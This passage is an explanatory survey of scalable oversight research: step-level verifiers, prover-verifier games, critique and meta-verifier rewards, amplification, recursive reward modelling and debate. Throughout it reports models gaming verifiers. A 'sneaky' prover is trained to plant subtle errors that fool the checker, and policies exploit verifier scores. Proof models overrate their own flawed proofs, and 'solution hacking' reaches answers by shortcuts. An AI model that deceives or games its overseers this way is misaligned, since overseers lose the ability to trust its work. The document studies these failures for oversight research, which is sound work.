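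The process verifier picked a correct solution from a large pool for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question, the process verifier chose correctly 72.9% of the time and the outcome verifier 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was right 61.3% of the time, so the outcome verifier improved on it by only 2.5 percentage points.

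That comparison is imperfect because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process verifier replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Step labels still produced the better verifier. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier also worked better than labels from the answer key, probably because solutions like the one about the garden get credit under the answer key.

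This was good evidence for labelling steps, but the researchers used the verifiers only to select solutions, not to train a policy, so the experiment could not show whether a policy would learn to exploit their scores. The labellers could also see the correct final answers, unlike a person supervising work with no known answer.

### Step labels without people

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, and harder material requires labellers with more expertise. Researchers soon found a way to automate the labelling. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes one version, Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution eight times from each intermediate step. The step's label depends on how often those completions reach the right answer.

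The automatic method measures whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the garden example, every continuation that adds up the four sides reaches 16, so the false second step could receive a perfect label. Going back to the answer key saves labour, but it also brings back some of the problem that step labels were meant to solve.

Process verifiers have more places to find a mistake than outcome verifiers, but they are still trained models making predictions, and they have other weaknesses. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process verifiers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and do worse than language models prompted to act as critics. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process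 verifiers' scores can exploit systematic errors in those scores.

### Training a verifier against a cheat

Training another model to fool a verifier, then showing the verifier the attempts that worked, can make it harder to exploit. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea, borrowing from the theory of interactive proofs. In the game, a weak but trusted verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question. A stronger, untrusted prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no.

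In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier answers no. The protocol is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

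The outcome depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to it, and any informative message will help the verifier answer "no" when that is correct. The prover gets no reward for those answers, so its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both commit at the same time, such a protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

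Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. Their verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
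2. The prover, a single large model, receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that score highly with the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that score highly.
3. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training examples. Both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the work, gives an example. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made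 the father 75. The verifier also became harder to fool, as new provers trained only to deceive it needed more and more training to find a weakness.

Human contractors also judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each, to test how the game affected human checking. The first test used a model trained only to get correct answers. Its solutions had grown long, worked the problem several times over and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on those of a less optimised model. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, even though it solved many more problems.

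Hurried human checkers became less accurate from round to round when they judged the sneaky prover's work. This suggests that errors that get past a small model tend to get past a hurried person too. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws, which Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using the sneaky prover to produce training material for critics, which would automate what OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs by hand for CriticGPT.

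In this experiment, the verifier stood in for the human checker only during training, which produced a model whose work she could check more easily. The method also depends on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

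### The price of legibility

In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Developers are unlikely to give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for clearer solutions if a competitor does not.

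Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. On grade-school problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% for the translated solutions. The ordinary game, run with the same small models, reached only 22.3%.

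This removes almost all of the loss in accuracy, at least for small models on easy problems. But the original game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check, and the researchers did not test whether the translated solutions were easier to check. A translated solution may also differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This doesn't matter if the judge only needs to know whether the answer is right, but it would mislead someone trying to learn how the solver works.

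All of these games need problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell which solutions to reward as helpful and which as sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write clear solutions to such problems will also write clear solutions to others, but they tested only one dataset.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Newer verifiers often write text before giving a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three types of verifier. The first answers yes or no on whether the solution is correct, the second gives a verdict on each step, and the third writes a rationale before each verdict. Writing a rationale lets the verifier work through the mathematics before giving a verdict, and gives a person something to inspect.

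Even when a verifier's verdict is right, its rationale may be worthless. Generative reward models, which compare two responses in writing and then choose one, are particularly prone to this. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and each lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to try to prevent this. Its data has 60,000 pairs of responses with a label for the better one, but only 12,000 of the pairs also have a human-written critique.

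A separate language model first turns each human critique into a rubric, a list of points that a good critique of those responses should make. A second model learns to write such rubrics for pairs that have no human critique. A third compares the verifier's critique with the rubric and counts the points it made correctly (*m*), missed (*u*) and got wrong (*e*). The critique's score is

F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

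A critique that makes three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The verifier's reward is 1 plus a multiple of this score if it chose the better response and 0 if it chose the worse one, so a good critique with the wrong verdict gets no reward.

Adding a reward for critiques to reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 65.9 to 69.2 for one small model and from 67.4 to 70.3 for another. The share of the second model's correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique fell from 25.8% to 17.1%. GPT-5.5 assessed reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

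Li and colleagues got better results the more human critiques they used, so human checking still mattered, though each critique now had more effect. The method also treats the preference labels as correct, so the verifier would learn any systematic mistake in them, along with plausible reasons for it.

### Checking the verifier's objections

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read proofs in ordinary mathematical language, list their faults and score them 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and the verifier's reward for each was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* is the mathematician's.

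Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives full marks even if it invented every fault it listed. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented faults no longer receives the full reward.

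The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so some of the rise may not reflect better analyses.

The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. When the researchers had asked such a model to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the self-assessment count for 24% of the reward and the proof for 76%. A proof that deserves a score of 0 earns nothing if the model calls it correct, but up to 24% of the maximum reward if the model gives it 0 and describes its real faults. The model earns the most by finding and fixing its errors before it submits the proof.

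As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and labelling them took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the following procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier examines the report several times and takes a majority vote on it.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses survive, the proof receives their score. If no reported fault survives, it receives 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

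The procedure makes many attempts to find an error and needs only one to succeed. It also relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure did all the labelling. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure. Extra attempts help less if they all tend to miss the same errors. A proof whose error escapes every attempt gets a score of 1 and becomes a training example, which teaches the next verifier to miss the same error.

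For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

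That is the strongest evidence in this section that a trained verifier can take over much of an expert's checking. Mathematicians were still needed to label the first examples and grade the final proofs, which they could do because competition mathematics has clear standards of correctness.

### Where checking can be trusted

Some proofs can be checked without a trained verifier. Lean is a language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every inference against fixed rules. The program isn't trained on examples, so it has no learned preference for confident prose that a policy could exploit. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows, barring a bug in the checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a check of this general kind as "checked rather than predicted", in contrast to a process verifier's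 score.

In competition mathematics, this reliability no longer requires giving up much performance. Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 did in ordinary language.

The difficulty is getting a task into Lean. Somebody has to write the question as a formal statement, and Lean cannot check whether that statement is what they meant. If the person who formalises the garden problem writes "perimeter" where the question asks for the area, Lean will accept a valid proof that answers the wrong question. Most tasks cannot be written as formal statements. A program could confirm all the arithmetic in the report on the city's drinking water and still pass the faulty table on page 41. No one knows how to state as a theorem whether it is fair to compare old plants with new ones, or whether the city should act on the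 result.

Partial checks fall between Lean and a trained verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* breaks a task into operations and tests whether each operation's output has the form specified in its definition. Such a test can show, for example, that a step returned a list of dates, but not that the dates are correct. Other researchers use formal tools to label the training examples for a step verifier, which makes the labels more trustworthy, but the verifier's output is still a guess on steps that the tools cannot handle.

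### Sound steps that prove too little

A solution with no false steps can also fail to support its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut that avoids the reasoning the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until it found six that gave the right product.

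The shortcut does little harm here, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying the six primes. A more worrying case in the same study is a chemistry problem in which the model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fitted and stopped, without calculating the percentage for the other candidates. Everything it wrote was true, but it had not ruled out the alternatives, and on another problem the same habit would produce a wrong answer with support that looked just as convincing.

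Experts in each subject labelled 300 solutions from three leading models and found shortcuts in 35.2% of them. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this figure overstates how common shortcuts are. A panel of AI judges then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that counted as correct came from shortcuts. The panel had missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found, so the true shares are probably higher.

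A checker that examines each step for errors did badly at identifying these solutions. The researchers tested it on 109 correct answers reached by shortcuts and 117 reached honestly. They report a precision of about 42%, so most of the solutions it flagged were not shortcuts. It passed 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions, usually for small slips. Those rates would give a precision of about 60% on this sample. They would give 42% if shortcuts made up about 31% of correct answers, so the reported figure may allow for shortcuts being rarer elsewhere. Either way, a flagged solution was only slightly more likely to be a shortcut than it had been before the check.

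Step checking was designed to find wrong steps, not shortcuts, so a process verifier cannot certify that a model has the ability a problem is supposed to test. When Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and let them give up instead, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instruction. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost score had come from shortcuts.

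The experts caught some shortcuts that an AI judge missed because they did the calculations themselves. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. The AI judge accepted this, but a mathematician tried the division and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Ren and colleagues concluded that better instructions would not fix errors like this, because the judge has to be able to do the relevant work. That requirement is hard to meet when a verifier is meant to check a more capable model.

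## Can a hard task be supervised by breaking it into parts?

A judge who cannot check a whole solution may still be able to check one part, as the mathematician did when he tested a single number by division. Amplification extends this to whole tasks by splitting them into easier questions for AI assistants. This has worked very well on puzzles that somebody already knew how to split, but much less well on film reviews and novels.

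### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure for tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. It works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and asks the current model a subquestion. She reads the reply, asks another, and continues for a fixed number of turns.
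2. She combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to predict her decisions, meaning which subquestions she asks and how she combines the replies. It then stands in for her on most questions, because her time is expensive.
4. The main model learns to give the combined answer directly, with no subquestions. This is the distillation step. The cycle then repeats with the improved model as the assistant.

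One of their examples compares two designs for a city's transit system. Part of the comparison is which design costs less over thirty years, illustrated here with invented figures. The person asks what each design will cost to build and to maintain. The question "What will design A cost to build?" then splits into "What did a similar line cost?" (€900 million) and "How does A differ from that line?" (it needs a tunnel, which adds €200 million), so building A costs €1,100 million. If similar work gives €1,000 million for building B, and maintenance comes to €300 million for A and €600 million for B, then A is cheaper by €200 million.

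At the start of training the model answers at random, so the person can only handle questions she could answer without it, and the model learns to answer those. Once it can give the cost of a similar line, she can use it to estimate construction costs, and once it can estimate construction costs in one step, she can use it to compare whole budgets. Each cycle adds about one level of subquestions. With three subquestions per question, ten levels would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, questions at the bottom, and the final model would approximate the result of that whole tree in a single answer.

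The same loop has produced superhuman play in board games. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing Go, alternated between using its network to search ahead and training the network on what the search found. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Every game of Go has a winner under fixed rules, so the results could be used to correct any mistakes the network had learned. But iterated amplification has no such external score. The standard for a good transit system depends entirely on how the person splits the question and weighs the replies, so the model learns her mistakes along with her values.

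### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed using the assistants to evaluate work instead. A first agent trains on ordinary human feedback about simple tasks. It then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, which later helps her evaluate the next. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for instance, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel. Her ratings train a reward model, and the novel-writing agent learns to score highly on it.

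The two methods use the assistants' replies differently. In iterated amplification, the replies go into an answer that the next model learns to copy, which keeps the new model close to what the person and her assistants could have put together. In recursive reward modelling, the new agent produces the whole answer itself, by any route, and the replies only affect its reward. This allows solutions that the person and her assistants would never have thought of, but the agent is also rewarded for exploiting whatever they fail to check.

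Leaving out a subquestion is therefore more dangerous in recursive reward modelling. Leike and colleagues warn that the list of things to evaluate must be exhaustive, because the agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant asks whether the plants in the water report are of similar age, training will favour unfair comparisons whenever they make the report more convincing. The researchers suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions.

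The two methods overlap. Leike and colleagues consider their method a form of iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of their own method to use a learned reward.

### What has to be true

Both methods need a task that a person can split into parts she can judge, with or without help, and good answers to the parts must produce a good answer to the whole. Christiano and colleagues argue that the split need not be efficient, and that even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, that is enough to train a better model.

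Errors must also not build up across levels or across generations of assistants. Leike and colleagues left this as an open question. If errors stay bounded, they suggest, one could argue by mathematical induction that the whole chain of agents is safe, since the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another.

Finally, distillation has to preserve the good behaviour of the slower process. A person can inspect every subquestion in the transit comparison, but the distilled model gives only its choice of design, which it may have reached in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces is often inefficient. It is also a risk for an overseer, because two procedures that agree on the training questions can disagree on others. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020)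 describes one safeguard, in which the person and her assistants periodically examine the model during training, but this helps only if they can recognise the problem.

### How errors add up, and what voting repairs

If an answer depends on 20 independent steps, all needed and each 99% reliable, the chance that every step is right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Redundancy can raise that chance a great deal. If three copies of the model answer each step and the majority answer is used, a step fails only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

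That calculation assumes the copies err independently. The last column below instead assumes that half of each copy's errors are shared by all three.

| Steps needed | One answer per step | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 0.6% |

Adding more copies would improve the third column but hardly change the fourth, because no vote can remove an error that every voter makes.

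Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can go when errors are mostly independent. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose a single move, and the system kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

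1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* above one half, this approaches 1 quickly as *k* grows, and the required *k* increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With *k* = 3, MAKER made every move correctly.

Some errors were still correlated. A few positions were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding any response that was too long or badly formatted. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. If the model had been more likely to give one particular wrong move than the right one, extra votes would have made that error more likely.

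This is an impressive result about carrying out a plan, but the researchers wrote the plan and put it in every prompt. Every step also had one correct answer that a program could match exactly. Votes would be harder to count if three assistants were giving opinions about whether a city should build a tunnel. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately set aside the harder problem of finding a winning strategy, and they do not know which important tasks are hard to split this way.

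### From puzzles to film reviews

The experiments in the original amplification paper also used puzzles. In one of the five tasks, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after eight, and then where an item starting from there would be after eight more. Another task was to find the shortest path through a network.

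A hand-written program took the place of the person. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this program per task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The model learned almost as fast with the program as it did from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. At each level, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several right answers from that level, but the losses were small enough for training to succeed. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that using a program that always splits the question correctly does not test whether people could do the same for real tasks.

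Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran experiments with people to test factored cognition, the idea that many small pieces of thinking, each done with little context, can together solve a large problem. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step of this argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

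The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations for it and 69% with the full two-level argument. With the full argument, judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Such a low rate of false approvals is useful for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving falsehoods, but rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgements separately at each depth, after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, two-level accuracy was 59%. Ought itself called the method brittle and could not show that two levels were better than one.

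Individual cases explain more than these averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence against the claim, such as one character's college degree, was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread. But he was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. Judges missed this difference, and the rebutter could not point it out because there was nothing to quote.

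### Summarising whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran the largest early test on a realistic task. Their system cut a novel into passages, summarised each one, then repeatedly joined and summarised the summaries until a single summary covered the book. Versions of GPT-3 wrote the summaries at every level. Human labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model was trained on both. The labellers saw only the text being summarised, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. If they had needed to read the whole book, each piece of feedback would have cost more than fifty times as much to collect.

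For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 and had two labellers read each book, write their own summaries and rate the model's. The best model received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for just over 15%. Human summaries were much better on average, and the model's often read like a list of events.

The ratings for whole books were also lower than the ratings at any single level of the tree, as one would expect if errors accumulate. The final summary can be wrong even when every labeller judges correctly from the text they are shown. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's "hand". The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level, who reads the summary and not the novel, would rightly approve a longer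 summary that repeats the error.

The tree makes such a mistake easier to trace, because anyone who doubts the proposal can follow it down to the original passage. The researchers also gave the model summaries of earlier passages for context. Neither measure helps much with a feeling that builds up over a whole book. If resentment between two characters shows only in small details, each detail may be too minor to be included in a chapter summary, in which case the person judging the top level will never learn of the resentment.

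Wu and colleagues did not test distillation. They did not train a model to summarise a whole book in one step, partly because GPT-3 could not take in that much text. They also divided the text by a fixed rule, so neither a person nor a model had to decide how to split the task. The experiment shows that feedback on parts can train a system to do a fairly large task, but it does not test the full method that Christiano and colleagues proposed.

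### Long agent tasks and reports

Developers now split tasks mainly because AI agents work for so long that nobody can follow every action. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a manager gives an agent one subtask at a time, with a goal, limits and acceptance criteria. An audit follows each subtask, and the manager plans the next one from a record that contains only independently verified facts. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop computer tasks, this raised one model's completion rate from 2.8% to 8.3%. On a small subset, it raised a stronger model's rate from 20.0% to 34.3%. These figures measure how many tasks the models completed, but not whether a person could tell the completed tasks from the many failures.

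*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, describes a healthcare system that is closer to oversight. It sends cases to tiers of AI agents modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower tiers caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors before they could affect a patient, which left most errors to the rest of the system. Removing those tiers reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried.

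*FS-Researcher* (2026) has an agent check each section of a written report against a checklist after finishing it, then check the whole report against a second checklist. The section checklist includes whether any claim lacks a citation and whether the section answers its main question. These checks are sensible, but the agent is checking its own writing. The faulty table in the water report could also pass them, since it may be properly cited and clearly presented.

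*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes a more selective approach. A monitor picks out the decisions in a long run that could change the result, and links each one to evidence the user can inspect. For the water report, it might flag the choice of which plants to compare. This takes the user far less time than reviewing every part, but she depends on the monitor not to leave out a decision that matters.

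### Knowledge that does not divide

The main objection to amplification is that some problems require one person to know a great deal. Engineers who design a product together spend much of their time explaining their parts to one another, because a problem with a laser may be best solved by changing the software or what the customer needs. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would probably do worse than ten, since none would understand enough to notice such solutions. The scattered evidence in the film reviews and the slow resentment in a novel are small examples of the same difficulty.

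Defenders reply that human organisations have problems a set of model copies would not. Christiano and colleagues note that the copies have no careers or departmental politics to worry about, and can work one after another when a task cannot be done in parallel. Developers could also refine one good way of working and give it to every copy with very little effort. These are fair points about bureaucracy, but they do not address the failures above, in which Ought's judges and the model that misread "hand" lacked context.

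Better splitting could supply some of that context. A person who can choose her next subquestion after reading the last reply is more likely to find the dance than a program that cuts a novel into equal lengths. Ought hoped that larger trees would leave room for nuance, and wanted to let rebutters make claims as well as quote. Both changes seem likely to help, but the person still has to suspect that something is missing before she can ask about it, and larger trees create more places for errors. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question which tasks people can usefully split and how to preserve the purpose of oversight when they do.

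The claim that a split only has to help a little is also weaker for oversight than for training. A team of copies that does 10% better than one copy gives the next model something to learn from, but the team may still share all of the single copy's blind spots, and the procedure would not reveal them. If ten assistants each review a part of the transit plan and all overestimate passenger numbers for the same reason, their agreement will look like ten independent pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modelling has no good way to combine such correlated judgements.

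*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision among specialists instead of having people split the task. A specialist who cannot say which answer is right may still be able to rule one out, as a cardiologist might say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. Ruling out an answer provides less information than identifying the correct one, but no single person has to understand the entire problem.

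*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge, on the grounds that people cannot split very complex tasks themselves. That may be unavoidable, but it lets the supervised system make the most consequential choice, which is how to split the task. A model could divide a bad argument so that every part looks sound, as Ought's experts did by hand with their claims about films, and even an honest model may find no split that exposes the error. In debate, a second model has an incentive to find the flawed part and show it to the judge.

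## Why might debate favour the truth, and when does the argument fail?

In debate, someone other than an argument's author has the job of finding its weak part. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one wins, the other loses, and training makes each better at winning.

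"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and Alice concedes if she has no good answer. Neither debater has to lie because, unlike opposing lawyers, they choose what to argue for and may choose the same answer. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

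The proposal depends on the claim that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph the judge could not see. The honest debater says it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it shows a dog, and that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each player may reveal one pixel, so the argument narrows until a single pixel settles it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against an opponent who knew how to play, but they thought the claim should be tested in each new setting.

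Honest debaters win more often when the liar has to commit to an answer early. In a small automated version of debate, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the digits if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if not.

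### How a limited judge can settle a very large question

Irving and colleagues supported their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. They replaced the human judge with a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone. NP is the class for which it can confirm a "yes" if given the right evidence. PSPACE is the class that a program can answer when its memory, rather than its running time, is limited in this way. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

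In the table, H is the judge's verdict on a question *q*, ∃*x* means "there is some *x*" and ∀*y* means "for every *y*".

| What the judge sees | In symbols | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(*q*) | P |
| Evidence *x* from one model | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice's argument *x* and Bob's reply *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A debate with many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

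Irving and colleagues illustrate the last row by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, so she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The judge checks only that 15 and 11 make 26. Bob, who has counted, objects to the upper range, where there are ten. Alice splits that range into 6 up to 75 and 5 above, and Bob objects to the 5. After at most seven splits, Alice is left claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime, and the judge can see that it divides by 3. For the primes up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won by disputing any range.

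The full argument for the answer is a tree with a branch for every number, but the judge checks only the branch the debaters dispute. A debate about the water report could likewise go straight to page 41. If Bob says the table there compares old plants with new ones and Alice denies it, the official can check when two of the plants opened.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. They use cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step against its inputs. If the computation has *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step Bob named and three more to check it.

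The problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, are provably the same as those in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and some fixed advice for each question length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing which bits to read at random hardly lowers this minimum.

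For a question of a million bits, the judge's work is at least 20 bits and grows with the length of the computation. The formula from Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion, although they put the figure at about 20 however complex the problem. Even 43 bits is tiny next to what Alice has to write, but a human judgement takes much more work than a bit. A lawyer may need an hour to decide whether one clause of a contract follows from another.

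### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and to a judge who never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues listed many ways people and trained models could fall short of these conditions. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. The judge may also find it hard to accept that refuting one weak point is enough to defeat a debater who made another point that persuaded her.

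The judge also has to follow the dispute to its end. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, Alice might claim that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Because she said "first", she can't switch to a later page if Bob defends the lemma. The debate then narrows to one inference, which the judge may be able to check even if it contains unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about judging an inference this way, and did not know whether people could do it reliably.

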